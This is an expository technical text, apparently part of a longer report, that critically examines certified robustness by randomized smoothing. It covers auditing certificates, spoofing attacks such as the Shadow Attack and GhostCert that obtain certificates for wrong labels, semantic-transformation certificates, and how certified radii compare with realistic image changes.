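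The errors are easy to miss in the averages. At σ = 0.5, real sampling certified 42.7% of the images to a radius of 0.5, and the predictions certified 41.6% to 43.1%. The method also understated the radius for 27% to 36% of the images, and the two kinds of error largely cancelled out.

### What Laplace-Bridged Smoothing guarantees

Lin and colleagues describe Laplace-Bridged Smoothing as a faster form of smoothing that preserves its formal guarantees and needs no training on noisy images. The method works as follows:

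1. It runs the network once on the clean image and calculates how the network's internal features respond to tiny changes in the input.
2. It assumes that this response stays linear under the full noise. It also adds some uncertainty about the last layer's weights. Together these give an approximate Gaussian distribution for the class scores.
3. It replaces that distribution with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family of distributions over sets of probabilities that sum to 1.
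4. It draws 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution and counts how often class A has the highest probability.
5. It puts this count into the Clopper–Pearson formula and computes the radius from the result as usual.

In step 4, Lin and colleagues count draws from the Dirichlet distribution, not labels from the network. This guarantees only that, with the stated confidence, the lower bound does not exceed the probability that A ranks first in such a draw. To certify g, they would also have to prove that this probability is no larger than the true p_A, and they do not.

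Their theorem covers only step 3. It limits the difference between the two distributions, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, to a constant times the spread of the class scores, plus smaller terms. The theorem assumes that the spread is small and gives no value for the constant, so nobody can subtract the error from p_A. By a standard inequality, even a divergence of 0.000002 allows an error of up to 0.001 in p_A.

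Step 2 has no error bound. Lin and colleagues justify the linear approximation when the noise vector is short, but at σ = 0.5 the noise vector for a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 28.

Their own results suggest the approximation fails badly. They compared the method with ordinary sampling at σ = 0.5 on networks trained without noise.

| Certified accuracy | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
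|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary sampling | 8.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing | 85.4% | 81.1% | 75.2% |
| ImageNet, ordinary sampling | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing | 67.0% | 58.2% | 46.5% |

The gap that Lin and colleagues present as an advantage of their method comes from different estimates of p_A. This is a fixed property of the network and the noise, and ordinary sampling measures it directly. A certificate at radius 1.0 requires a p_A of at least 0.977. For at least two thirds of the CIFAR-10 images, the new method put the correct class above that level, but in sampling the class received no more than about half of the votes. The 8.4% is close to the accuracy of guessing among ten classes, so g probably mislabels most of these images even before an attack. The radii do not protect f either, since f is an ordinary network with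 no defence.

Some faster methods do have a proof. Lin and colleagues timed Voráček's betting method, which counts real votes, at 1.2 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 9.8. With networks trained on noise, its certified accuracy stayed within 0.6 percentage points of ordinary sampling's. The method in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* also saves most of the computation, but it gives a marginal guarantee.

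### What an auditor should ask to see

For each input, the developer should supply the number of times the network ran and the votes for each class, with separate counts for the sample used to choose the label and the sample used to set the radius. The auditor can then recompute every radius. A radius above 1.91 at σ = 0.5, with 100,000 noisy copies and α = 0.001, cannot have come from the standard procedure. Each vote must be a label the network itself produced. Whole-number counts don't prove this, because Laplace-Bridged Smoothing also produces them.

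The auditor needs the name and version of the random number generator, every seed, and a record of how the program divided the seeds among parallel processes. With these, the auditor can regenerate the noise and look for repeated arrays.

The code that makes the noise shows whether σ depends on the input and how the program handles rounding. The auditor should compare it with the code that answers queries, which has to use the same σ for an altered image as for the original.

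If the developer has replaced sampling with a prediction or an approximation, they have to prove a numerical bound on the resulting error in p_A and subtract that bound before computing the radius. A close match in average accuracy can't replace this proof.

The auditor should also recertify a random sample of the images, using a trusted generator and a new seed. If a fifth of the radii are too large, a sample of 30 images has a 99.9% chance of including at least one of them. At 110 seconds per ImageNet image, recertifying 30 takes less than an hour. In the running example, the radii from two correct runs usually differ by less than 0.02, so a second radius of 1.0 would be strong evidence of a fault. But repeating the runs would not reveal a σ chosen separately for each input, because every radius would come out the same. The auditor can find that fault only by reading the code and the proof.

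## Checking whether the certified label is right

The certificate in the running example guarantees that g returns A for every input within 1.145 of x, but not that A is the right label. Even after an auditor confirms the noise, the code and the vote count, x may be a picture of something else. CERTIFY never uses the true label, so it certifies g's mistakes in the same way as its correct answers.

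### Stable mistakes

In *Position*, Cullen and colleagues give the extreme example of a classifier that ignores its input and returns one fixed class with probability 0.75. At σ = 0.5, this gives a radius of about 0.34 for every possible image, including a blank one. On a test set with ten equally common classes, the classifier is right 10% of the time. If it returned that class every time, CERTIFY would give every image the maximum radius of 1.91, and the accuracy would still be 10%.

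Trained networks also make mistakes that persist under noise. PREDICT returned a wrong label, instead of abstaining, for 30% of the ImageNet images that Cohen and colleagues tested, and CERTIFY would certify any of those labels that got clearly more than half of the votes.

A wrong certified label does little harm on a labelled test set, because the developer can compare each certified label with the true one and count only the matches. A deployed system has no true label to compare with, and an attacker may have altered the image before the system received it.

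### Certifying test images and received images

A certified defence can offer a distributional or an individual guarantee (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020, *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*). For a distributional guarantee, the developer certifies labelled test images in advance and reports the share certified with the right label and a large enough radius. Cohen and colleagues' figure of 43% on CIFAR-10 means that for roughly 43% of new images from the same source, no attack shorter than 0.5 can make g wrong, but it does not show which images these are.

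To give an individual guarantee, the system runs CERTIFY on each image it receives. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* describes this as the standard use of a certificate, in which the system accepts the label if the image is certified at the required radius and otherwise abstains. The certified ball is then centred on the received image. This image may differ from the original, which the system does not have.

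Let x be the original image and x′ the received one, and suppose CERTIFY returns A with a radius of 1.145 for x′. If the attacker moved the image by less than 1.145, then x lies inside the ball around x′. Unless the certificate is one of the rare false ones, g(x) is also A, so the attack has not changed g's prediction. Being able to infer this is the main reason to certify received inputs. But A may still be wrong, because g may have mislabelled the original too.

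If the attacker moved the image by 1.145 or more, x is outside the ball, so the certificate guarantees nothing about g(x), and the original could have had any label. The operator cannot tell from CERTIFY's output whether x is inside the ball, because CERTIFY computes the radius from x′ alone, and an attacker could have reached the same x′ from many different originals.

The inference also needs a distance that is the same in both directions, as L2 distance is. Some measures of change don't have this property. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* gives the example of an attacker who inserts words into a text. Getting back from the received text to the original means deleting words, so the system needs a certificate against deletions.

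Two true certificates with different labels also give a minimum distance that an attacker must have moved an image. Suppose g labels the original "cat" with a certified radius of 0.5 and the altered image "dog" with a certified radius of 1.145. No point can have both labels, so the two balls cannot overlap, and the images must be at least 1.645 apart. A system that accepts only labels with larger certified radii therefore forces an attacker to make larger changes.

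Larger changes are an obstacle only if people would notice them. L2 distance is a poor measure of how noticeable a change is, because brightening every pixel value by 0.1 moves a 224-by-224 colour image an L2 distance of 39.

### How the Shadow Attack works

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, exploited this weakness to obtain spoofed certificates, which are valid certificates for wrong labels on manipulated inputs. Most attacks look for the shortest change that moves an image across the boundary between two classes. The altered image lies just past the boundary, where its noisy copies get different labels and the certified radius is close to zero. Their Shadow Attack sets no maximum length for the change, so it can move the image well into the region of a wrong class, where nearly all noisy copies get the same wrong label.

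The attacker needs access to the network's weights. For a chosen wrong class, they look for the change δ that minimises

average loss on noisy copies of x + δ + λ₁·TV(δ) + λ₂·C(δ) + λ₃·D(δ).

The loss is small when f confidently assigns the wrong class. Averaging it over 400 noisy copies pushes them all towards the same label, which is what produces a large radius. The other three terms keep the change inconspicuous, and the λ values set their weights:

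- TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels of δ. It favours soft shading over grain.
- C measures the average size of the change in each colour channel. Total variation alone would not limit this, because adding the same amount to every pixel leaves it at zero.
- D measures how much the changes to red, green and blue differ. When D is small, the attack makes parts of the image lighter or darker with little shift in colour.

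In a simpler "one-channel" version, the attacker makes the same change to red, green and blue, so D is zero.

Ghiasi and colleagues ran 300 steps of gradient descent per attack, although ten steps were enough on CIFAR-10. Any wrong label will do for the attacker, so the method tries every wrong class and keeps the best result. On ImageNet they tried only ten of them, because trying all 999 for each image would have taken too long. In one example, the network labelled the noisy copies of an altered image of a black swan "hook". In another, the altered image had a certified radius of 0.24, compared with 0.13 for the original.

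### Spoofed radii and natural radii

The one-channel attack succeeded on 98.5% of the images for which the smoothed classifier did not abstain, and the three-channel attack succeeded on all of them. The table compares the certified radii of altered and natural images, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Dataset | σ | Mean radius, Shadow Attack | Mean radius, natural images |
|---|---|---|---|
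| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.22 (0.005) | 0.14 (0.056) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.35 (0.062) | 0.30 (0.111) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.65 (0.14) | 0.47 (0.234) |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.85 (0.442) | 0.78 (0.556) |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.31 (0.109) | 0.30 (0.109) |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.38 (0.191) | 0.61 (0.217) |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 0.64 (0.322) | 1.04 (0.519) |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that their altered images have larger radii on average than natural ones. This is true at every noise level on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet only at σ = 0.25, and only by 0.01. At the two higher noise levels on ImageNet, the altered images had radii about 38% smaller. This is probably in part because the ImageNet attack tried only ten wrong classes, while the CIFAR-10 attack could pick the best of all nine. An attacker with more computing time could expect larger radii on ImageNet.

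The Shadow Attack still worked on smoothed classifiers trained on adversarial examples, a method from Salman and colleagues that increases certified radii. At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, natural images had a mean certified radius of 0.60 with this training, and Shadow Attack images had a mean of 0.65.

The attack also works on certificates that involve no sampling. CROWN-IBP, a deterministic defence, calculates how far changes within a set limit for each pixel value can spread from layer to layer, and issues a certificate if they cannot change the label. The attack on it uses the same loss term that trains the network to earn certificates. The figures below are averages over several CIFAR-10 networks, converted from the published error rates.

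| Largest change per pixel value | Networks | Natural images with the right label and a certificate | Attacked images with a wrong label and a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 9 small | 42.5% | 46.1% |
| 2/255 | 8 large | 46.1% | 50.2% |
| 8/255 | 9 small | 27.9% | 33.1% |
| 8/255 | 8 large | 28.8% | 32.7% |

So attacked images received certificates for wrong labels more often than natural images received certificates for right ones. (The paper's discussion gives the attack's success rate at 2/255 as roughly 15%, which does not match its table.) When the attack was designed only to produce a wrong label, without regard to the certificate, the error rate was about 50% higher.

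CROWN-IBP samples no noise and has no failure probability. Spoofing therefore does not depend on sampling error, and a smaller α would not prevent it.

### Smaller changes and chosen labels

The Shadow Attack makes large changes to the whole image. In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, Vo, Haq and colleagues (2025) tested whether smaller changes to parts of the image would be enough. Their attack, GhostCert, uses an image-segmentation program to divide the image into regions with natural outlines. It then scores each region by how much it influences the network's answer and alters only the five highest-scoring ones. The attacker caps the L2 length of the change at a value between 2 and 10.

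In one example, the original image had a certified radius of 0.40. The Shadow Attack moved it by 13.28 and obtained a spoofed radius of 1.14, while GhostCert moved it by 4 and obtained 1.23. In a second example, GhostCert moved an image by 6 and again obtained 1.23. Vo and colleagues certified with 1,000 noisy copies, which limits the radius to 1.23 at σ = 0.5, so the wrong class probably received every vote in both GhostCert attacks.

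The experiments tested attacks on three defences, using 100 correctly labelled ImageNet images in each setting: a single smoothed network, a smoothed ensemble of three networks, and DensePure, which removes noise from each copy with a diffusion model before classifying it. At σ = 0.25, GhostCert succeeded on nearly 100% of the images against the ensemble, while the Shadow Attack levelled off at about 40%. Against DensePure, GhostCert succeeded on 30% to 100% of the images, depending on the permitted length, and the Shadow Attack on 30% to 65%.

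These rates overstate how often the attacks spoofed a certificate, because an appendix defines success as any outcome other than a certificate for the original label, including abstention. The paper's targeted attacks are a stricter test, since they succeed only if the image gets a certificate for a class chosen in advance. Against the ensemble at σ = 0.25, GhostCert's targeted success rate was above 80%, compared with just over 20% for the Shadow Attack. GhostCert's rate was lower at higher noise levels. Against the single network at σ = 0.5, between 38% and 84% of its targeted attacks ended in abstention.

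Choosing influential regions matters mainly for targeted attacks. In a small test on 20 images, with the ensemble at σ = 0.5 and a maximum length of 10, GhostCert reached the chosen class for 30% of the images. The same attack on a random half of the pixels reached it for 5%. When any wrong outcome counted as a success, both attacks succeeded on 90% of the images.

There is less evidence that the changes are invisible. Vo and colleagues showed online workers pairs of altered images, one made by GhostCert and one by the Shadow Attack. The workers chose GhostCert's image as the more natural one 58% to 74% of the time. This comparison does not show whether people would notice anything wrong with a GhostCert image on its own.

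An attacker may not need a large certified radius. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that searches for altered images with a wrong label and any certified radius above zero, because a radius of exactly zero would probably prompt an inspection. At σ = 0.5, the attack found such images for 91% of the CIFAR-10 images and 63% of the ImageNet images it was tried on. It makes the smallest change it can, so it is suited to attacking systems that accept any certificate, while GhostCert is suited to attacking those that require a large radius.

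### A certificate cannot show whether someone attacked the input

In *Position*, Cullen and colleagues state the general result as a theorem. Both correct and incorrect labels can be certified, so a certificate does not show whether anyone has attacked the input. They object to the common description of a certified radius as a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, because it assumes the certified input is clean and correctly labelled. Strictly, the radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different label. If the certified input is itself adversarial, that nearest input may be the clean original.

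No certificate can guarantee that an input has not been manipulated. An attacker could have moved the received image by 0.1 without changing its label, and the certificate in the running example would still be true. It rules out only a change shorter than 1.145 that altered g's answer. Some descriptions of certificates contradict the theorem. Even Ghiasi and colleagues introduce certified classifiers as offering "a rigorous guarantee that the input is not adversarially manipulated".

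Cullen and colleagues conclude that today's certificates may provide more "security theater" than security, meaning that they make people feel safer than they are. They answer two objections. The first is that any certificate improves security, even if the protection is incomplete. They accept this, but reply that a company that hears the word "guarantee" may neglect other defences against adversarial examples, so the overall effect could still be harmful. The second is that certificates are currently for technical users, and that researchers are not responsible for what other people expect from certificates. They reply that technical users also need a clear account of the limits, and that decisions in a company often involve people who do not know the details.

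The charge of security theatre is a prediction about how people will behave. The paper supports it with an analogy to differential privacy, where guarantees can turn into advertising, and calls for research on how the presentation of certificates affects what users expect. The theorem does not depend on that research.

A certificate guarantees a constant prediction if the attacker's changes are smaller than the radius, which is useful whenever something keeps the changes that small. Cullen and colleagues accept this guarantee, but they go too far when they argue that the only reliable, actionable information from current methods is the absence of a certificate. That absence is also weak evidence of an attack, because CERTIFY abstains on many natural images.

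### Attacks outside the threat model

Ghiasi et al. and Vo et al. both say that their attacks do not make any certificate false. For a spoofed image x′, g returns the wrong label throughout the stated ball, as certified. A defender of smoothing can add that the threat model covers only changes smaller than the radius, so the method does not guarantee protection against these attacks.

This is a good defence of the theorem, but it helps the operator only if attackers cannot make larger changes. For example, suppose the only untrusted step is a file converter, and the operator can verify that it changes no pixel value by more than 1/255. The converter can then move a CIFAR-10 image by at most 0.22, so a certificate with a larger radius guarantees that the conversion did not alter g's answer. But if strangers can upload any image, nothing limits the distance from the original, and the threat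 model is an assumption about the attacker that the certificate does not test.

### Small radii as a warning sign

A small radius is an unproven indicator that an image has been spoofed. Adversarial examples often lie near a boundary, and Cullen and colleagues accept that these examples may tend to have smaller certificates, but they call this a heuristic with no theoretical backing.

The Shadow Attack results show that rejecting images with small radii can increase the share of spoofed images among those accepted. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, spoofed images had larger radii on average than natural ones, and their radii varied less. If the radii in both groups roughly follow a bell curve, a system that rejects every image with a radius below 0.47 will reject about half of the natural images but only about 10% of the spoofed ones. If 1% of incoming images are spoofed, they will make up about 1.8%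 of the accepted images.

The check would work better on ImageNet at the same noise level, where a cutoff of 0.61 would still reject about half of the natural images but pass only about 11% of the Shadow Attack images. GhostCert removes much of this advantage. Its average spoofed radius against a single network on ImageNet was close to or above the average radius of the original images. Its radii stayed below the originals' against the ensemble at σ = 1.0, so how well the check works depends on the defence as well as the attack.

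With a cutoff that accepts only radii of at least 1, an attacker provably has to move the image by at least 1 to change g's answer. A large radius is not evidence that the label is right, though a small one may justify a closer look at the image.

### Certificates for rotations and colour changes

Another response to spoofing is to certify changes that people tend to overlook. Researchers have adapted smoothing to rotations, shifts, blur and changes of brightness or contrast, which they call semantic transformations because they leave the picture's meaning intact. The program applies each transformation by a random amount instead of adding noise to the pixels. To certify rotations, for example, it rotates the image by many random angles and counts the votes.

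The usual theorem then applies to the angle, provided that rotating twice is the same as rotating once by the sum of the two angles. If the random angles have a standard deviation of 10° and the lower bound on p_A is 0.989, no rotation of less than 22.9° can change the label.

Digital images do not quite meet this condition. A rotated pixel rarely lands exactly on the pixel grid, so the computer estimates the new values from neighbouring pixels. Turning an image by 20° and then back does not restore the original. Fischer and colleagues point out that this breaks the inference from a received image to its original. If an attacker turns x by 10° to produce x′, a certificate for x′ may cover all rotations up to 30°, but no rotation of x′ gives exactly x, so the certificate does not guarantee that x had the same label.

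Fischer and colleagues put an upper limit on the estimation error and use ordinary Gaussian smoothing to make the classifier robust to changes of that size. They propose several ways to find the limit. The one with the strongest guarantee uses only the received image and computes a set that contains every original it could have come from. The guarantee then holds for that particular image, but the method takes a lot of computation and its limits are loose. Another method needs less computation because it estimates the limit from training images, but its guarantee holds for a new image only with a stated probability. The tightest limits come from known test images and give no guarantee for received ones. The earlier methods for rotations that they compare had the same restriction.

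*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) certified the widest range of these transformations. The table shows its results on 500 ImageNet test images. The last column gives an undefended network's accuracy under actual attacks with the same limits. Without attacks, that network's accuracy was 74.4%.

| What the attacker may change | Certified accuracy | Undefended network under attack |
|---|---|---|
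| Brightness by up to 40% | 70.0% | 18.4% |
| Contrast and brightness by up to 40% each | 61.4% | 0.0% |
| Position by up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | 46.2% |
| Angle by up to 30° | 30.4% | 37.0% |
| Size by up to 30% | 26.4% | 49.8% |
| Blur, position, brightness and contrast, within narrower limits | 32.8% | 4.0% |
| Size and brightness by up to 30% each, plus an L2 change of up to 0.05 | 22.6% | 4.8% |

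The benefit is large for brightness and contrast changes, which ordinary L2 certificates do not cover at any useful strength. For rotation and scaling, certified accuracy is lower than the undefended network's accuracy under attack, partly because smoothing lowers accuracy on unaltered images (to 46.2% for rotation).

Each certificate covers only the transformations and ranges it specifies. The attacker in Li and colleagues' threat model can choose only the settings of a known transformation, such as one number for brightness. In the one-channel Shadow Attack on a 224-by-224 image, the attacker chooses 50,176 numbers, one for every pixel. The certificates don't cover the result, which may look like a change of lighting but is not a uniform brightness change or any other transformation in the table. They also don't cover GhostCert's changes to selected regions.

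Certification is harder when it must cover several kinds of change at once. In *General Lipschitz*, a 2023 paper on certifying semantic transformations, certified accuracy was 62% for contrast and brightness together. It fell to 6% when the attacker could also shift the image, even though the limits on contrast and brightness were narrower. *GSmooth* (2022) notes that earlier smoothing methods handled only simple transformations with convenient mathematical properties, and tries to extend smoothing to more complex ones.

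Training for these certificates can also improve accuracy under changes they don't cover, but without a guarantee. Li and colleagues tested their networks on ImageNet pictures with severe simulated fog, snow, frost and similar damage. Accuracy was 21.9%, compared with 18.3% for an undefended network and 25.7% for AugMix, a training method that offers no certificates.

Semantic certificates share the limitation that Cullen and colleagues describe. If g gives an image the same wrong label at every angle up to 30°, the system can issue a true rotation certificate for that label.

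## Comparing the certified radius with real perturbations

A certificate with the right label is useful only if its radius covers the changes an attacker or a file converter would make. The radius in the running example is 1.145. An operator can judge whether that is large enough by comparing it with the L2 length of the changes they expect.

### The length of common changes

Image files usually store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so adjacent levels differ by 1/255 of the full range. Within the running certificate's radius of 1.145, an attacker could change about 85,000 of the 150,528 values in a 224-by-224 colour image by one level each. Turning a single pixel from black to white would exceed that radius, because it changes three colour values by the full range and so has a length of √3, or about 1.73.

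If every value in an image changes by the same amount, the length of the perturbation is that amount times the square root of the number of values. This square root is 388 for a 224-by-224 colour image and 55 for a CIFAR-10 image.

| Change | Length, 224-by-224 image | Length, CIFAR-10 image |
|---|---|---|
| One colour value from 0 to 255 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Last binary digit of every value set to zero | about 1.08 | about 0.15 |
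| Every value shifted by one level | 1.52 | 0.22 |
| One pixel from black to white | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Last two binary digits of every value set to zero | about 2.8 | about 0.41 |
| Every value shifted by ten levels | 15.2 | 2.17 |
| A patch covering 1% of the image, changed by half the range | 19 | 2.8 |

The rows on binary digits assume that zeros and ones are equally common in those positions. On the larger image, the running certificate covers only the first two changes in the table.

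Compression software often reports error as a peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, which converts directly to an L2 distance. For a 224-by-224 colour image, a ratio of 40 decibels corresponds to a distance of 3.9 from the original, and 30 decibels to 12.3. The ratio would have to be at least 50.6 decibels for the compressed image to fall within a certified radius of 1.145.

The length of a sideways shift or a small rotation depends on the picture. If neighbouring values typically differ by five levels, moving the picture sideways by one pixel has a length of about 7.6, although few people would notice. Cullen and colleagues say that for geometric changes in general, the distance may not reflect how hard a change is to make or detect. They add that current certificates are often too small to rule out imperceptible perturbations. The change of one grey level in the table is an example, since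 nobody would see it.

Radii of this size still rule out some real attacks. Cohen and colleagues attacked an ordinary network with the same design as their base classifier, and its accuracy fell well below the accuracy they could certify with smoothing. An undefended network can fail under much smaller changes than a smoothed one provably withstands.

### The same radius on images of different sizes

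A radius of 1.0 equals a change of 4.6 grey levels in every value of a CIFAR-10 image, but only 0.66 levels in every value of a 224-by-224 image. The same visible change is longer on a larger image because it affects more values. Enlarging a picture from 56 by 56 to 224 by 224 by repeating each pixel makes every change four times as long.

Cohen and colleagues argue that smoothing need not get weaker as resolution rises, because a larger image remains recognisable under more noise. Averaging each four-by-four block of a 224-by-224 image divides the standard deviation of independent noise by four, so noise at σ = 0.5 becomes σ = 0.125 on the resulting 56-by-56 image. A developer can therefore use a larger σ on the larger image, and the certified radius grows in proportion. However, a larger radius on a larger image may not cover perturbations that are any more visible.

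### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Most of the progress in certified accuracy since 2019 has come from a design that Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2022. It passes each noisy copy through a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, and then through an ordinary classifier.

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) improved this design in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. The diffusion model misestimates some of the noise, so the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on. They searched for the noise that caused the most damaging errors and trained the classifier on the resulting images. The table compares their ImageNet figures with older ones and with *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, the method that certifies its choice of σ. The third column shows the better result from two noise levels at each radius.

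| Radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Carlini design, as rerun for *Dual Randomized Smoothing* | *Dual Randomized Smoothing* | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 64.4% | 60.6% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 52.4% | 48.0% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 34.8% | 33.6% | 56% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 24.0% | 17.0% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | not given | not given | 29% |

(Cohen and colleagues' summary table lists σ = 0.5 for the 19%. This must be a slip, because no certificate at that noise level could exceed 1.91 with their sample size.)

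The last column comes from only 100 test images, so 64% could easily be 54% or 73% on the full test set. The comparison with the Carlini design on the same 100 images is more informative. With its classifier retrained on ordinary denoised pictures, that design certified 59 of the test images at a radius of 1.0 and 22 at a radius of 3.0, compared with 64 and 29 for the new method.

A radius of 1.5 is just under the length of a perturbation that changes every pixel value by one grey level. For between a third and a little over half of ImageNet images, the best methods can guarantee that no perturbation up to about that length changes the prediction.

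A claim to the best result depends heavily on which earlier methods the paper includes. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7% on ImageNet at a radius of 1.5, ahead of every method it compares, but Hedayatnia and colleagues had reported 56%. Figures for the same design also vary between papers. For the Carlini design at a radius of 2.0, the rerun for *Dual Randomized Smoothing* gives 24.0%, Hedayatnia and colleagues' rerun gives 30%, and *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) cites 29.5%. A lead of two or three points over a figure from another paper is therefore weak evidence of progress.

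The denoising step is also slow. In the paper on Gaussian mixtures, the diffusion design took almost 26 minutes per ImageNet image, and the paper's own method was 9 to 12 times faster. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) reports certifying an image in 53 seconds, with better accuracy than the diffusion methods it was compared with.

On CIFAR-10, the gains since 2019 are largest at the larger radii.

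| Radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Salman and colleagues, 2019 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61% | 74.9% | 69.6% |
| 0.50 | 43% | 63.4% | 62.8% |
| 0.75 | 32% | 51.9% | 54.6% |
| 1.00 | 22% | 39.6% | 46.6% |

Salman and colleagues' method, which trains the network on adversarial examples, still has the highest figures in this comparison at the two smaller radii. Certified accuracy falls quickly beyond a radius of 1.0. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* reports 17.8% at 1.25 and 6.7% at 2.0. A radius of 2.0 is equivalent to a shift of slightly less than ten grey levels.

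Lipschitz certificates are most competitive with smoothing at very small radii. Hu and colleagues certified 81.7% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.14 and 55.8% at 0.42. Smoothing certifies more than 55.8% even at the larger radius of 0.50.

### Converting an L2 radius to other norms

Many threat models limit the L-infinity norm of a perturbation, which is the largest change to any single input value. If an attacker may change each of d values by up to ε, the perturbation's L2 norm can be as large as ε√d. An L2 certificate of radius R therefore covers all of these perturbations only if ε is at most R/√d.

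For a 224-by-224 colour image, an L2 radius of 1.0 converts to a limit of 0.66 grey levels per value, and the running certificate converts to a limit of 0.75. Standard image files store whole levels, so any altered value changes by at least one level, and the converted running certificate covers no altered files. The original L2 certificate covers many, including those that change up to 85,000 values by one level each.

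The conversion loses less on smaller images. On CIFAR-10, the running certificate covers changes of up to 5.3 levels per value. A common L-infinity limit is eight levels. Covering that would require an L2 radius of 1.74, and at σ = 0.5, more than 99.97% of the noisy copies would have to receive the same label to reach that radius.

Cullen and colleagues state the general rule as a theorem. Suppose a certificate covers radius r in the Lp norm, and the attacker's changes are limited in the Lq norm. Adversarial examples may then exist at any Lq size above

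min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1) · r.

When q is smaller than p, the minimum is 1 and the certificate guarantees the same radius in the attacker's norm. For example, an L2 radius of 1.145 also covers every change whose L1 norm, the sum of its absolute values, is less than 1.145. When q is larger than p, the guaranteed radius shrinks as the number of dimensions d grows. With p = 2 and q infinite, the factor is 1/√d, as above.

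They also write that an attacker who switches to another norm can negate any certificate. This is true only if the attacker can make changes larger than the certified radius converted to that norm. The certificate still holds below that limit, which the theorem gives exactly. The practical difficulty is that the limit is very small for large images.

An attacker who puts a sticker on an object makes large changes to a small area of the image, which L2 certificates cover poorly. Changing every pixel value by half the range in a square patch 32 pixels wide, about 2% of a 224-by-224 image, produces a perturbation with an L2 length of about 28. Certificates designed for patches do much better. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) compares several methods on ImageNet at this patch size and reports certified accuracies between 45.5% and 73.6%. These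 certificates cover changes of any strength, but only inside the patch.

### An L-infinity budget beside an equal L2 radius

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* uses the number 0.05 with two meanings. The attacker can directly control between 14 and 27 features of the network traffic, depending on the dataset, and the smallest budget in the threat model lets them change each one by 0.05. The paper also reports certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.05, which a reader could easily mistake for a guarantee against those changes.

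The paper warns against this. An L2 radius of 0.05 covers changes of only about 0.010 to 0.013 per feature, but an attacker who uses the full budget can move the input by 0.19 to 0.26 in L2 distance. The paper therefore also reports the share of inputs certified at the larger radius needed to cover the full budget. The table gives both shares at σ = 0.25 for the language models LLaMA3-8B (first) and Qwen3-8B (second).

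| Dataset | Features the attacker controls | L2 radius needed | Certified at 0.05 | Certified at the radius needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 14 | 0.19 | 76%, 68% | 69.4%, 55.0% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 25 | 0.25 | 82%, 100% | 65.0%, 100% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 27 | 0.26 | 4%, 10% | 3.0%, 3.6% |

The conversion loses much less here than on photographs because there are so few dimensions. Adding noise only to the features the attacker controls helps keep the number of dimensions small. On the first two datasets, most inputs have radii large enough to cover the attacker's budget.

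The threat model also includes budgets of 0.15 and 0.30 per feature. Covering 0.15 would take a radius of at least 0.56, but the paper draws only 200 noisy copies per input, which limits the radius to 0.46 at σ = 0.25, so no certificate in the table could cover either budget. The attacker can also switch binary flags in packet headers. Switching a flag changes its value by 1 on the paper's scale, which exceeds all of these budgets and every certified radius at σ = 0.25.

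### How far attacks have to go beyond the radius

The certified radius is only a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier and found an adversarial example within 1.5 times the radius for 17% of the images and within twice the radius for 53%.

For roughly half of the images, then, the radius was at least half the true distance to a different label. The other half may be more robust, or the search may have missed an adversarial example, since a failed attack doesn't prove that none exists. Some of the gap between the radius and the true distance probably arises because the number of noisy copies limits how large R can be. The rest arises because the theorem assumes the worst possible base classifier.

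This slack does little to narrow the gap between certified radii and everyday changes to an image. Doubling the radius in the running example gives 2.29, which is equivalent to changing every value in a 224-by-224 image by about 1.5 grey levels. The patch in the first table changes the image by more than eight times that distance.

### Radii that are too large

A classifier should give different labels to pictures of different classes. If the certified ball around one picture contains a picture of another class, g must mislabel at least one of them, because the certificate guarantees that both get the same label.

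*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) examined this problem on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. An ordinary adversarial example exploits an overly sensitive classifier, changing its label but not the digit, whereas the paper's attack changes the digit while the classifier keeps its old label. This attack could reduce the true accuracy of adversarially trained and certified defences to the level of random guessing. Defending against changes that are small in a simple norm encouraged this kind of error because, according to the paper, such norms do not match how people judge whether two pictures show the same thing.

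The certificates are still true, because the predicted label does not change within the ball. But certified accuracy counts these cases as successes, because it compares the predicted label with the true class only at the centre. Once the radius exceeds the distance at which the digit itself changes, higher certified accuracy means the classifier is guaranteed to make more mistakes.

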